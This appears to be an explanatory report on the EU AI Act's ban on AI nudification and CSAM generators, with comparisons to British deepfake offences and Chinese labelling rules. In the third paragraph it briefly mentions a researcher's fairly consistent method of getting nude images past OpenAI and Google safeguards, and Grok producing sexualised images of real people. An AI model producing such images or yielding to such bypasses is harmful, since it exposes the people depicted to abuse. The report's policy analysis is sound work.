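On December 2, 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate CSAM and on those that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The European Commission confirmed this in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is part of a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text.

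Many general-purpose image editors could produce such material in the wrong hands, so the law sets conditions for banning their sale or release:

banned = intended purpose OR (foreseeable AND reproducible AND inadequate safeguards)

A commercial app that advertises undressing people meets the first condition. An ordinary image editor falls under the ban only if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification" and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that people observe or report. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

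The law doesn't say what failure rate counts as reliable, so regulators will have to interpret it. The main version of ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed a prohibited picture for 0.52% of OpenAI's sexual test prompts, which may seem reliable. But White Circle's method of getting nude pictures from recent OpenAI and Google models worked fairly consistently, so it could count as a reproducible outcome. If it does, how quickly each company fixed the weakness might matter as much as its average failure rate.

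Several borderline cases will also depend on interpretation:

- **Swimwear.** Much of what Grok produced in January showed people in bikinis or underwear. Such a picture may fall outside the ban if authorities decide that it doesn't show "intimate parts".
- **Retouching.** Brightening an existing nude photograph isn't covered, because the law excludes edits that neither increase exposure nor change the sexual activity shown.
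- **Open-weight models.** A browser tool that undresses people on request seems a clear target. It is less clear whether loading a small add-on counts as "significant technical modification" of the original model.
- **Testing for CSAM.** The ban makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence. The protection for authorised testers could therefore vary between countries.

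The ban also covers using a system for these purposes, but the AI Act generally excludes private, non-professional use. Deepfakes that people make privately therefore fall mainly under national criminal law.

According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and order a company to keep its records. It must publish its decisions and any penalties. Those decisions will be much better evidence of the law's effect than its text, but on December 5 the ban had been in force for only three days.

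Laws against such tools can also be too broad. Minnesota passed its own nudification ban, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. In Techdirt, Mike Masnick condemned both nudify apps and Grok's conduct but argued that the law was so broad that it violated free speech rights. The EU's conditions address part of that objection because a company with adequate safeguards can still sell a general image editor, though it is unclear what "adequate" means.

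### Offences in Britain and labels in Europe and China

British law concentrates on the person who makes or spreads the picture. In England and Wales, sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been an offence since January 2024. Since February 2026, it has also been an offence to create one or ask someone else to. The ban on requests matters because many people ask others to make these pictures, as the thousands of requests on 4chan showed. Police still have to identify anonymous users, who may live abroad.

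The EU and China also require companies to mark AI-made media. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format. Systems placed on the market from August 2, 2026 had to comply at once, while older ones had until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

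A picture can meet this requirement without a visible label, because a machine-readable mark may be invisible. Article 50 separately requires businesses that publish deepfakes to disclose them, but someone who posts one privately has no such duty. China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, cover more of the steps between the generator and the viewer. They require marks in the metadata and, in many cases, visible labels. Social platforms must check the metadata and label any generated content they find. Users can ask for a file without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

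On paper, China's approach fixes the weakness that the Washington Post found, because it makes the platform responsible for telling the viewer. Researchers could test whether it does so in practice by posting the same marked files on Chinese and European platforms and counting how many still had a visible label a day later.
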